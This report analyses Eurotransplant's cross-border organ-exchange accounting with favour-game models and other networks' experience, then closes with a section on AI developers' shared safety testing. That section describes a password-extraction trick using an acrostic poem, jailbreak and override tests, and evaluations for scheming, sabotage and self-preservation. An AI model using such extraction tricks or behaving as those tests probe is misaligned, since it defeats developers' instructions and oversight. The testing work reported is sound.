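The kidney and liver systems differ most basically in how their match lists work. Kidney patients from different countries compete for points on a common list, so extra points can move a kidney across a border. Elective liver patients abroad rank below domestic ones whatever their score, so balance points would rarely get them a liver without the priority a debt gives.

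Urgency alone does not make debts necessary. Eurotransplant uses running balances for hearts and counts them directly in the ranking, even though many heart patients cannot wait long either.

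## Does the accounting keep exchange fair, and what makes countries comply?

Most Eurotransplant members exchange kidneys in nearly equal numbers. There is less evidence on livers. No study of either organ has compared exchange with and without the accounts, so nobody has shown how much the accounts contribute.

### How even is the exchange?

Smits, Persijn and colleagues explain in *It takes six to boogie* (2004) that the 1996 kidney point system aimed to balance exchange between countries, shorten waits, improve offers for patients with rare tissue types, and achieve good survival of the transplanted kidneys. Persijn and De Meester reported very promising results after only a few months in *Demand, supply and allocation in Eurotransplant* (1997). In 1998, De Meester and four colleagues published an evaluation of the first year and found that the system had corrected the imbalances between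 countries.

The 1998 finding is weak evidence that the accounts themselves work. It compares one year with the period before it, and the same reform changed how much waiting time and tissue matching counted, which would have redirected kidneys even without the accounts. Two of the study's five authors, Wujciak and Opelz, had designed the system.

De Ferrante and colleagues tested their kidney simulator with more recent data, which cover Eurotransplant's two main kidney programmes from April 2021 to 2024 (the paper gives both January and December as the end month). A country's rough net export is the number of kidneys its donors supplied minus the number of transplants carried out there.

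| Country | Kidneys from its donors | Transplants in the country | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 632 | 648 | −16 |
| Belgium | 1,098 | 1,034 | +64 |
| Croatia | 316 | 296 | +20 |
| Germany | 3,697 | 3,699 | −2 |
| Hungary | 473 | 496 | −23 |
| Netherlands | 1,236 | 1,247 | −11 |
| Slovenia | 168 | 129 | +39 |

About 1,350 of these transplants used a kidney from another country, but no country's difference exceeds 64. Germany is almost exactly even despite its low donation rate. Some surpluses are smaller than they look because 65 patients received two kidneys but count as one transplant each.

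Slovenia did less well, because its surplus, though small, equals 23 percent of the kidneys its donors supplied. Slovenian patients may have received some kidneys in return through combined transplants or the programme for patients with many antibodies, neither of which the table includes.

Balances can also change direction. *PRESS RELEASE on Hungarian organ donation and transplantation data for 2025*, from Hungary's blood and transplant service (OVSZ), reports that the country transplanted 198 kidneys from deceased donors that year, 56 of them from abroad. At most 142 Hungarian kidneys stayed in Hungary. DIATRA's *Eurotransplant* (2025) lists 205 kidneys for Hungary in the first eleven months, apparently counted by the donor's country. If so, and if surgeons transplanted all of them, Hungary exported at least 63 kidneys and became a net exporter. A running balance should produce such reversals,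 but they could also happen by chance.

Across all organs, Germany is still a net importer. In 2025 it received 233 more organs than it sent abroad, about 7 percent of the 3,256 transplants that DocCheck's *Organspende in Deutschland* reports. Its kidney exchange was even in the earlier period, so most of the difference probably comes from other organs, unless the flow of kidneys has changed since.

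The accounts cover only some of the livers that cross borders. In the data that de Ferrante and colleagues used for their liver simulator, 1,248 of the 6,418 livers transplanted between 2016 and 2019 crossed a border. At least 174 of those 1,248 went through the fallback procedures for livers that might otherwise go to waste. These procedures create no debt, so a country can import more livers than it exports for years and still owe nothing.

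### What the simulators could test

Researchers could use the simulators to make part of the missing comparison. They could set the weight of the balance points to zero, or switch off the liver debts, and see which countries gained or lost organs.

The kidney simulator seems accurate enough for a rough answer. Over 200 runs, it averaged 1,081 international transplants in the main programme for donors under 65, 9 percent below the actual 1,187. Even the upper end of its usual range, 1,164, was too low. But it came within eight transplants of the actual total for every country in that programme, so it understates how many kidneys cross borders more than it distorts who receives them.

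The liver simulator has the opposite weakness. It averaged 1,245 international transplants, close to the actual 1,248, but gave Belgium 55 too many and Austria 35 too few. De Ferrante and colleagues attribute the Belgian error mainly to leaving first-come, first-served offers out of the model.

None of the published case studies tests removing the accounts. The kidney studies cover tissue matching, patients with antibodies, and age matching. The liver studies cover Belgian exception points and a new formula for the medical score.

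Such a run would still leave out how countries would react. The simulators take donor supply from historical records, and the liver case studies assume that centres accept and decline offers as before. A simulation could estimate how many kidneys Belgium would lose without balance points, but not whether Belgium would then invest less in finding donors or leave Eurotransplant.

### Why countries pay

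When one country owes another a liver, the computer program puts the creditor's patients ahead of the debtor's, as it did for Croatia on the Dutch match list. The duty officer follows the list, so the debtor country never has to decide whether to give a liver back. Eurotransplant's *One waiting list* calls the system objective because the match list is the same whichever duty officer arranges the allocation. To keep a particular liver at home, a government would have to override a system to which it had delegated allocation under its own laws.

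A country in deficit would also struggle to change the rules in its favour, because it cannot weaken the formula on its own. Eurotransplant has a general assembly, a board, a supervisory board, two advisory councils and eight advisory committees. De Ferrante explains in *The way forward* that the committees recommend changes, but the board and the national authorities must approve them, which often requires consensus.

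The same requirement slows improvements. National authorities could not agree on proposals to give matching on one important tissue marker its own priority tier, partly because the change would have sent many more kidneys across borders. According to de Ferrante, the slow process has strained relations, and some member countries question whether Eurotransplant should help develop allocation rules at all.

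The accounts also depend on honest claims of urgency, because a high-urgency (HU) patient can draw a liver from any member country. Medical review of every request guards against false claims. The debt is a modest further deterrent, because if a centre obtains a foreign liver by exaggerating a patient's condition, elective patients in its country will have to give way later. In most countries, however, many of those patients are on other centres' lists. In Austria, each centre carries its own debts, so its own patients have to give way.

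Compliance is much weaker where the match list does not enforce it. A kidney patient whose antibody screening is out of date receives no offers, so the centre has a strong reason to send new results. Centres have less reason to report what happens after a transplant, and several have stopped.

Blood sodium is another example. Most patients' sodium levels were missing from Eurotransplant's database because the old liver score did not use them, even though laboratories almost always measure sodium together with the other blood values in the score. The United States began requiring centres to report sodium in 2004, twelve years before it used the values for allocation. De Ferrante considers the centres' complaints about workload valid and recommends automatic reporting, which has already worked for donors' tissue types.

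Centres can also decline organs, and often do. Kofler, Krendl and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the potential of non-transplanted donor organs*, analysed 100,260 organs reported to Eurotransplant between 2014 and 2023. Of these, 15 percent were not accepted by any centre, and another 16 percent were accepted but not transplanted. The share that no centre accepted rose from 14.8 to 17.8 percent over the decade. Some of these organs were unusable, but the decision also depends on the surgeon's judgement, and fewer organs are used at night and on weekends.

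A debtor cannot escape its debt by declining organs, because the creditor decides whether to accept a repayment. But a country could contribute less by failing to identify donors in its hospitals. The accounts would not show this, because they count only organs that cross a border and reach a patient.

### What happens to a country outside

Members can leave, as Switzerland did. The reason for its withdrawal is unclear, so the case offers little evidence on whether the accounts help keep countries in the group. It does give some idea of what a country loses by being outside it.

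Switzerland now belongs to the South Alliance for Transplantation, whose members include France, Italy and Spain, according to *International Perspectives on Pediatric Split‐Liver Allocation*. It also uses FOEDUS, a platform through which European countries offer organs that have no suitable recipient at home. In 2024, surgeons transplanted 224 organs obtained through the platform, as Swisstransplant's *FOEDUS platform across Europe* (2025) shows. Eurotransplant's eight members exchanged about 1,600 organs that year.

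Switzerland does fairly well out of these arrangements. It imported 69 organs in 2025 and exported 25, according to Swisstransplant's *Statistics 2025* (2026). But a platform for leftover organs offers little to a patient who needs an organ that someone in the donor's country could also use. *Importance and Potential of European Cross-Border Deceased Donor Organ Allocation* recounts that Switzerland set up a European waiting list for children's hearts in 2009 because many children on the Swiss list had died waiting. Access to organs for such patients is probably a stronger reason to stay in Eurotransplant than any formal penalty for leaving.

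### How centres gamed urgency and waiting time

The worst known abuses involved the medical data used to rank patients, not the accounts between countries. In July 2000 Eurotransplant began sorting liver patients into four urgency classes: T1 for high-urgency patients, T2 for chronically ill patients who had suddenly deteriorated, and T3 and T4 for less urgent cases. Patients in the lower three classes earned points for their class, waiting time and location.

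A patient's class depended partly on how a doctor graded fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. Members of Eurotransplant's liver committee worried that centres exaggerated these grades and "tried to push their candidates into a T2 status", according to the minutes from January 2006. The minutes record this suspicion but give no measured rate of abuse.

Waiting time counted so heavily that centres also gained by registering patients early, before they needed a transplant. De Ferrante writes that this contributed to a tenfold growth of the liver waiting list between 1991 and 2006, though the point system began only in 2000 and so cannot explain all of the growth. Early registration also made waiting time a poor guide to who needed a liver soonest. Even T2 patients in Germany waited more than 200 days, and the patients who had waited the shortest time had a higher risk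 of dying.

In December 2006 Eurotransplant replaced the classes with a score calculated from three blood tests. Waiting time now decides between elective patients only if they are otherwise equal. For kidneys, waiting points depend on time on dialysis, so a centre cannot gain points just by registering a patient early.

Laboratory values are harder to stretch than a doctor's impression, but a hospital still has to report them truthfully. In 2012 investigators discovered that doctors at several German transplant centres had manipulated patients' data to move them up the liver list, in some cases by reporting dialysis that had not taken place. The liver score treats a dialysis patient as having the highest countable level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. For a patient with normal creatinine, a false report of dialysis could therefore add:

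```
9.57 x ln(4.0 / 1.0) = 13.3 points
```

A patient's score would rise from 22 to 35, and their estimated risk of dying within 90 days from about 15 to 80 percent. Elective livers usually stay in the donor's country, so most of the people pushed down the list would have been other German patients, and balanced accounts between countries would not have revealed the fraud.

Germany responded by making deliberate false reporting a criminal offence, requiring doctors from several specialties to decide jointly on listing, and auditing transplant programmes on site. Donation fell after the scandal. DocCheck reports that the 2025 rate of 11.8 donors per million was the highest since 2012. The scandal is only one possible reason for the low rates in between.

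Exception points are a legal way to raise a patient's score. Nearly half of Belgium's liver patients receive them, and most of these scores rise every 90 days, which makes it harder for other patients to reach the top of the list. In February 2025 the Belgian liver committee asked Eurotransplant to cap them at 28 points. Because exception points usually count only for livers from the patient's own country, generous rules in Belgium mainly affect other Belgian patients.

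### Should patients lose priority because of their country's record?

Eurotransplant's members have called equality of opportunity "the most important factor for allocation", but the kidney figures are hard to reconcile with that. In April 2021, 65 percent of the patients registered for a kidney were in Germany. Over the following years, patients in Germany received 49 percent of the transplants in the two main programmes, almost exactly the share that German donors supplied. Their median wait is about nine years, according to *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*.

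The case against the accounts is that patients have almost no control over how many organs their country donates. Few people would accept a hospital that ranked its patients by how many organs their home towns had donated. A patient in Aachen cannot change Germany's consent law or make its hospitals report more donors, and earns no points for carrying a donor card for thirty years. Someone with the same disease a few kilometres away in Belgium or the Netherlands may be treated years sooner.

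The best reply is that Belgian patients didn't choose their country's laws either, and would wait longer if Belgian kidneys went wherever the queues were longest. Some of those kidneys are available only because Belgium presumes consent and its hospitals find donors. A country that could not protect its own patients within the pool might also leave, and German patients who need a rare match or an urgent liver would then be worse off than they are under the accounts.

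The penalty is also smaller than the objection implies, because a country loses priority for having received more organs than it sent, not for having few donors. If Germany's kidney balance is zero, its patients rank level with those of any other country with a zero balance, however low Germany's donation rate is. German patients wait a long time mainly because Germany has too few donors, and the balance points limit how far foreign kidneys can make up for the shortage.

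The argument that losing priority encourages countries to find more donors is less convincing. If that were true, Germany's donor rate should have risen since the system began in 1996, but it has stayed near the bottom. Most patients do not know that the balance affects them, so there is little reason to expect public pressure.

The case for the accounts therefore depends largely on whether countries would leave the pool, or share less, without them. If they would, keeping the pool makes the accounts reasonable, even for patients who lose some priority. Otherwise, it is hard to justify ranking patients by their country's balance.

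The objection is stronger for livers than for kidneys. A kidney patient who loses a few points can usually stay on dialysis until the next offer. A liver debt can put a patient from the creditor country ahead of a sicker person in the debtor country, who has no equivalent of dialysis. The debt arose because an urgent patient in the debtor country received a liver, but the person who now has to wait did not benefit from that transplant.

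## When do debts and credits sustain cooperation, and how have other networks fared with them?

Nobody has tested what Eurotransplant's members would do without their accounts. But economists have worked out when self-interested parties keep helping each other, and other organ networks have tried debts, credits and free exchange.

### The repeated favour game

The simplest model has two parties who deal with each other indefinitely. In each period, each party has probability p of needing help. When one helps the other, the receiver gains b and the giver loses c. Both parties discount the future by a factor d, so a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth d today. If either refuses to help, the other never helps it again.

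A party asked for help compares the cost today with what it would lose later. In an average future period it receives help worth p × b and gives help that costs p × c, so it gains p × (b − c). Adding up all future periods, with discounting, multiplies this gain by d / (1 − d). Helping therefore pays if:

```
c <= d x p x (b - c) / (1 - d)
```

With d = 0.95, p = 0.05 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.95 × (b − 1).

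| Value of help (b) | Value of future cooperation | Cost of helping now | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.55 | 1 | Both parties help |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | Both parties refuse |

In the second case, help still benefits the receiver twice as much as it burdens the giver, and both parties would be better off if they always helped. Cooperation fails because the giver bears that burden immediately but waits an average of 20 periods before it needs help itself. Raising d slightly, to 0.96, would be enough to make helping worthwhile.

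Urgent liver transplants resemble the first case because the receiver's patient may die within days, while the sender's elective patients usually have to wait longer. When help benefits the receiver ten times as much as it burdens the giver, cooperation survives even if each party needs help only once in about 170 periods.

### When one party seldom needs help

Now suppose that party B still needs help with probability 0.05, but party A needs it less often. A country with many donors, such as Belgium, could be in A's position. A's condition becomes:

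```
c <= d x (A's probability x b - B's probability x c) / (1 - d)
```

The table keeps b = 10, c = 1 and d = 0.95.

| A's probability of needing help | A's average gain per period | Value of future cooperation to A | What A does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 8.55 | Helps |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 2.85 | Helps |
| 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.57 | Refuses when B asks |
| 0.004 | −0.01 | −0.19 | Leaves without waiting for a request |

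A starts to refuse when its probability falls below about 0.0103, roughly a fifth of B's. Below 0.005, it gives more than it receives and has no reason to join. Between these two values, A gains from membership on average but would still leave the first time B needed help, so it might look loyal for years if nobody asked it for any.

A ledger can keep A in the arrangement by limiting what B receives to what B gives. If A needs help with probability 0.008 and gives no more often than it receives, future cooperation is worth roughly 19 × 0.008 × 9 = 1.37 to A, which is more than A loses by helping. But B then gets help with at most about one in six of its requests, and each unmet request forgoes a gain of 9.

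One party could promise to return two favours for every one it receives, but that promise is worth little to a partner that rarely needs favours. Eurotransplant's liver debts largely avoid this problem because every member has elective patients waiting, so even a country with few emergencies can use the liver it gets back.

### Debt limits and forgiveness

In the basic game, everyone can see a refusal. In practice, a surgeon who keeps a kidney for a local patient may have a good medical reason, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is so. If the other members ended cooperation after every suspicious case, they would soon end it by mistake.

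*Trading Favors* (Markus Möbius, 2001) models two parties who exchange favours when only the party able to do a favour knows that it has the opportunity. They keep count, and each does favours until it is a fixed number ahead, then stops until the other has done one in return. A party that hides its opportunities eventually reaches its debt limit and gets no more help, so nobody has to prove that it cheated.

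A party that has reached the limit goes without help, even if it has been honest and unlucky. With a higher limit, the parties miss fewer opportunities to help. But a party that is already far ahead gains little from another credit that it may not use for years, so it has less reason to keep helping. The best limit therefore depends on how patient the parties are and how often they can help.

Hauser and Hopenhayn, in *Trading Favors: Optimal Exchange and Forgiveness* (2008), looked for a better arrangement in the same setting. They found that the parties do better when the amount owed for a favour depends on the current balance and when claims change in value over time. Forgiving some of a debt brings the parties back from the limit sooner, but forgiving it too quickly would leave no reason to do favours, since the giver could not count on anything in return.

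*Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) models one party trusting another that may or may not be able to return the benefit immediately. In the model, cooperation works better if the favour owed shrinks after periods in which nothing happens. In some versions, an occasional punishment that hurts both parties sustains more cooperation than a record of favours does.

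Eurotransplant's kidney balance covers only one year, so older debts drop out, which is a crude form of forgiveness. Its liver debts don't lapse this way. These models give some reason to prefer the kidney rule, but they describe two parties trading similar favours and offer little guidance on organs of different quality.

### Too few credits or too many

When a network has more than two members, they can use credits that any member will accept. A babysitting cooperative of about 150 couples in Washington did this in the 1970s, as Joan and Richard Sweeney described in 1977. Couples earned scrip by looking after other people's children and spent it when they went out. When scrip was scarce, most couples stayed at home to save it, which left others with little chance to earn any. Exchange recovered after the cooperative issued more scrip, but it later issued so much that couples had trouble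 finding a babysitter.

Kash, Friedman and Halpern analysed credit systems in *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007). In their model, a member works for others only while it holds fewer credits than it wants. If credits are scarce, many members have none to spend when they need help. Adding credits helps until everyone has enough and nobody will work. The best supply lies just below the level at which the system collapses, so a designer who aims for it risks overshooting. A few members who help for free can make everyone better off, but too many can also cause a collapse, because the others no longer need to earn credits.

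A ledger of debts uses a debt limit in place of scrip. Letting each member owe up to nine favours is equivalent to giving each member nine credits at the start. Exchange stalls if the limit is too low, but without any limit a member can keep receiving favours and never return them.

### The American kidney payback rule

The closest parallel to Eurotransplant's liver debts was an American rule for kidneys. Organ procurement organisations there each recover organs in their own area, under the rules of the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Most kidneys stayed local, but organisations had to send some to perfectly matched patients elsewhere.

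*Allocation of Deceased Kidneys* (2013), the network's policy as of February that year, sets out the payback terms. An organisation incurred a debt when it received a kidney for a perfectly matched patient. It could also agree to incur one when it received a kidney for a combined transplant or for a patient with antibodies against most donors. The organisation had to repay either kind of debt with a kidney of the same blood group, from a donor aged 6 to 59 who met certain quality criteria. Organisations with larger debts faced more serious consequences.

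| Debts | Consequence for the organisation |
| --- | --- |
| 2 in one blood group | Must offer its next suitable kidney as repayment |
| 6 in one blood group | Loses access to some kidneys for combined transplants |
| More than 9 in total | Referral to the network's standards committee, together with all its transplant centres |

A central office offered the repayments to organisations with at least two outstanding claims in that blood group, starting with the oldest claims. An organisation that arranged a perfect-match transfer itself through the network's computer system lost the credit unless it reported the transfer within five business days.

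Debts from before the nine-debt limit did not count towards it. Each organisation negotiated with the kidney committee how many of these older debts to settle each year. These negotiations suggest that some organisations had more debts than they could settle quickly.

In 2012 the committee recommended abolishing the whole system. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* gives several reasons. Several organisations had trouble reducing their debts because their creditors turned down the kidneys they offered. Penalties fell on every transplant programme in an area, even if only one had run up the debt. Kidneys sent as repayment tended to spend longer in cold storage than kidneys transplanted locally, and the committee could not see a clear benefit in shipping them "purely for administrative purposes". The committee had adjusted the rules over the years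 without apparent improvement.

The committee did not report how many debts were open or how often creditors refused, so it is hard to judge how serious these problems were. But combining refusals with penalties was clearly a bad design. A creditor could turn down a poor kidney and keep its claim, as Croatia could with the Dutch liver. The debtor then stayed just as close to its limit and risked being penalized for its creditor's decision.

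OPTN (2013) then announced that it would end the payback system once it had updated its software. UNOS, the non-profit organisation that runs the network under a federal contract, lists the end of payback offers among the changes in the new allocation system. According to Transplant Living, the new system took effect in December 2014.

Computer simulations had not suggested that abolishing payback would reduce the number of transplants. They averaged 11,531 recipients under the old rules and 11,595 in a version without payback. That version also changed how waiting time counted and which blood groups could receive certain kidneys, so the small increase cannot be attributed to ending payback alone. The simulations also could not test whether organisations would cooperate less.

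The new rules called for more sharing. Patients with antibodies against nearly all donors had been receiving 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without such antibodies. OPTN proposed giving the hardest-to-match patients priority across the country, and it expected more kidneys to leave the area where they were recovered. It could drop the debts and still ask for more sharing because federal rules bind procurement organisations to the network, whereas a country that felt exploited could leave Eurotransplant.

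### Scandiatransplant's retreat from wide sharing

Scandiatransplant, founded in 1969 on Eurotransplant's model, now serves Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. In its first two years, 278 of 430 transplants used a kidney from another centre. *To Share or not to Share* (Bak-Jensen, 2008) traces what happened next, mainly from the Danish side.

| Year | Share of kidneys exchanged between centres |
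| --- | --- |
| 1971 | Almost 75 percent |
| 1975 | 35 percent |
| Late 1970s | About 50 percent |
| 1985 | 15 percent |

The figure first dropped years before the arrival of ciclosporin, the usual explanation for its low level in 1985. In the early 1970s, unpublished statistics from the network showed little connection between the quality of the tissue match and the result of the transplant, and surgeons and kidney specialists no longer saw why they should send a kidney away. Ciclosporin, an anti-rejection drug, later made poorly matched kidneys much safer to use.

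One case from 1971 illustrates their doubts. A helicopter carried a kidney across Denmark in a snowstorm for a boy who was supposedly a perfect match. The next morning, the laboratory discovered that it had used the wrong tissue data and that the match was poor, but the kidney worked for twelve years.

In terms of the favour game, help now benefited the receiver less, but the giver still gave up as much. Sending a kidney away took it from a patient the local doctors knew, and a centre might not get back as many kidneys as it supplied. Doctors rarely challenged the rules openly, but they ignored them when they thought this was justified, and the network responded by loosening its criteria. Even doctors in Denmark, the main receiver of kidneys in the 1970s, sometimes preferred to keep the kidneys they had.

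Scandiatransplant survived by requiring less exchange between centres, which now send each other kidneys mainly for patients who would otherwise be hard to treat. By the late 1990s, a centre that received a kidney under the exchange criteria had to return one within six months, and compliance was reportedly almost complete.

Payback was still in use in 2023. According to the European Society for Organ Transplantation's *Final report of the workshop ‘Management of transplant patients with HLA antibodies’* (2023), centres exchange about 20 percent of transplanted kidneys, including payback. If each kidney sent out led to another being sent back, half of the exchanged kidneys would be repayments. Moving that many kidneys to settle debts would be a considerable burden, though those kidneys also treat patients.

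The best-documented benefit is for patients with antibodies against most donors. In 2008, more than half of them had waited over two years, while 80 percent of patients without antibodies received a kidney within that time. The next year, Scandiatransplant began searching all its centres for donors whose tissue these patients could tolerate. The programme had led to 278 transplants by 2020, about 23 a year, and the kidneys lasted about as long as those in other transplants.

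Even so, the donor pool is too small for many patients in the programme. In a recent analysis of 111 of them, only four could expect more than 1 percent of donors to be suitable. A European project found that 195 of 724 such patients, or 27 percent, would have a better chance in another region's donor pool. For these patients, the benefits of exchange between networks could far outweigh the drawbacks.

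### Switzerland and exchange without payback

Switzerland exchanges organs through FOEDUS, the European platform for leftover organs, on terms that explicitly rule out payback. The receiving country organises and pays for the organ's removal and transport, and owes nothing else.

*Importance and Potential of European Cross-Border Deceased Donor Organ Allocation* counts 1,483 offers on the platform between June 2015 and December 2021. Of these, 287 led to transplants, including 123 liver transplants. France made 344 offers and Switzerland 330, together almost half of the total. Surgeons abroad transplanted fewer than 14 percent of the organs Switzerland offered.

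This generosity is easy to explain, since a country gives up almost nothing by offering an organ that nobody at home can use. The condition for cooperation therefore holds even for a country that rarely needs help, and it matters little if the exchange is lopsided. Eurotransplant joined the platform in February 2022, and by the end of August its members had offered 42 organs, of which two were transplanted. The Netherlands alone transplanted 20 organs from other countries on the platform in the same period. A payback rule would have put the Dutch deep in debt for using organs that would probably have gone to waste.

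Free exchange has also helped some very sick children. The death rate on the Swiss waiting list for children's hearts fell from over 70 percent in 2009 to below 20 percent in 2017. A study, mostly by staff of the Swiss transplant organisation, attributes the fall to cross-border exchange, though other treatment may also have improved.

Switzerland has a separate agreement with France for urgent liver patients. According to *International Perspectives on Pediatric Split‐Liver Allocation*, urgent Swiss patients can join the French liver waiting list if they meet the criteria France sets for its own highest urgency level.

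### Credits in kidney exchange programmes

Kidney exchange programmes help patients who have a willing living donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors, and longer chains are possible. A larger pool allows more swaps, so countries have begun to combine their programmes. Sweden's programme now includes Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway, and the organisers plan to extend the model across the European Union. Lund University's *Kidney transplant programme saves lives, and tax payer money* (2026) reports that waits of up to two years have fallen to six months.

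A combined pool can still favour one country over another, so researchers have designed credits that carry over from one matching round to the next. Before each round, the system calculates each country's fair share of the expected transplants from what that country adds to the pool. It then raises or lowers this share by the country's credit from earlier rounds to set its target. The table follows one invented country.

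| Round | Fair share | Credit from before | Target | Actual transplants | Credit afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| 2 | 9 | +2 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| 3 | 10 | +1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The computer first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Many sets of swaps usually reach that number, and the computer picks the one closest to the countries' targets. The credits therefore never reduce the number of transplants in a round, whereas the American rule could send a kidney farther just to settle a debt.

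Benedek, Biró and colleagues tested this method in simulations with up to fifteen countries in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2022). Minimising every country's deviation from its target, starting with the largest, made the results up to 52 percent more balanced than minimising only the largest deviation. The simulations take the patients and donors as given, so they can't show whether countries would hold back their easiest cases.

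American hospitals hold back some patient-donor pairs from national kidney exchange programmes, because they can match the easy pairs themselves and submit only the difficult ones. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues estimated in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that fixing this and related problems could increase the number of exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent. One of their remedies is to reward hospitals according to how many additional transplants each pair makes possible, since counting every pair equally would give hospitals little reason to submit the valuable ones. A hospital would get more credit for a group O donor, whose kidney is widely usable, than for a group AB donor.

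### Which features recur in the systems that lasted

Eurotransplant and Scandiatransplant have kept some form of ledger for decades. Their members give up organs that their own patients could use, and they can leave or quietly stop sharing. FOEDUS manages without a ledger because its members give up almost nothing, and the American network could drop its ledger because its members had to share anyway. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the favour game, in which a ledger matters only if helping means giving something up and players can refuse.

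The two ledgers that have lasted, Eurotransplant's and Scandiatransplant's, also cover only a limited part of the exchange. Eurotransplant's liver debts arise only from urgent and combined-organ transplants, and Scandiatransplant cut back sharing after doctors stopped believing in its benefits. A ledger could not have sustained Scandiatransplant's earlier level of sharing, because even guaranteed repayment gives a centre little reason to swap one kidney for another of similar value.

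Networks need some way to clear old imbalances. Eurotransplant drops them from its kidney balance, while Scandiatransplant set a deadline for repayment. The American network had to negotiate over debts that had built up before it introduced a limit. Liver debts have no set end, although linking cancels some of them.

The systems that have lasted differ on who should bear a debt. Scandiatransplant and Austria's liver centres assign it to the centre that received the organ. Most Eurotransplant countries spread it over all their patients, much as the American rule spread penalties over every programme in an area. The American programmes complained about this, and Eurotransplant's arrangement is open to the same complaint. Eurotransplant's arrangement may cause less resentment because a liver debt only changes the order of the match list and does not expose a hospital to disciplinary proceedings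 for something another hospital did.

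## What do AI developers already share for safety testing?

AI developers already let outsiders test their models, and they sometimes warn each other about weaknesses. The best-documented arrangements involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. One of these was a roughly equal exchange between the two competitors.

### The swap between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results at the same time in late August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

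The access was shallow. According to OpenAI (2025), its testers reached the Claude models through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards because they would have interfered with the tests. The safeguards trained into the models stayed in place, and the tests were partly meant to examine them.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI wanted to know | Result |
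| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model keep to its original instructions when a user tries to override them? | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others |
| Jailbreaking | Can a user trick the model into ignoring its safety training? | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Does the model invent facts? | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more |
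| Scheming | Does the model deceive people or work against their instructions? | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best |

In one test of the first kind, OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it. One prompt asked for a poem whose first letters spelled the password, and added that the password was not "mushroom". Opus 4 wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom". Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on this test.

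Anthropic used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, meaning none consistently pursued aims its developer had not intended. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. The other three OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

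The results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations its testers had developed against specific OpenAI models, which may have made the Claude models look better. The exercise was more useful for finding blind spots. OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios on subjects its own tests had neglected, such as whistleblowing.

Both companies gave and received access at the same time, so neither owed the other anything afterwards and they needed no ledger. The exercise resembled a direct swap in a kidney exchange programme more than a liver debt. The companies also didn't have to solve the problem of measuring access, since each could compare what it was offering with what it was getting.

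### Four companies and one evaluator

OpenAI expected more standardised testing tools to make future rounds easier. However, an outside evaluator ran the closest later exercise. This was METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions.

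Each company gave METR private information and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In return, each company received a private report. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed about them, but METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

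METR therefore saw much more of these companies' models than OpenAI and Anthropic had shown each other in 2025. Outside testing had become more thorough in the meantime, so the two exercises are not directly comparable. But a developer has reason to prefer an evaluator like METR to a competitor, because METR does not sell a rival model.

METR was an intermediary between the four companies, somewhat as Eurotransplant is between its members, but it kept no balance of what each had given and received. A company that gave METR more did not gain a claim on the others. All four gained a public report covering the whole group, which none of them could have produced alone.

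An intermediary also holds several competitors' secrets in one place. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Warnings between companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable weaknesses, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model.

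The members share this information with each other, not with the public. The agreement is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning does not have to send one back. It is reciprocal only in that every member may receive what the others choose to report.

That could be enough for some kinds of information. If one company discovers a trick that works on everyone's models, it can warn the others and still use the knowledge itself, whereas a country that sends a liver abroad no longer has it. A company has less reason to report its own failures, because competitors learn about the weakness too. Since the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether some members mostly receive information and share little.

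OpenAI has also begun publishing reports on its own models' misbehaviour. It released six in September 2026, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Competitors can read them for free and owe nothing in return. The programme is voluntary, though separate laws require some incident reports.

### Tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network. In the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. In later rounds, institutes tested models in ten languages and checked whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

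Each institute contributes staff to these tests and, for the language tests, people who can judge answers in its own language. All the institutes can use the combined results. The developers had to contribute little to the first round because anyone can download and run Llama.

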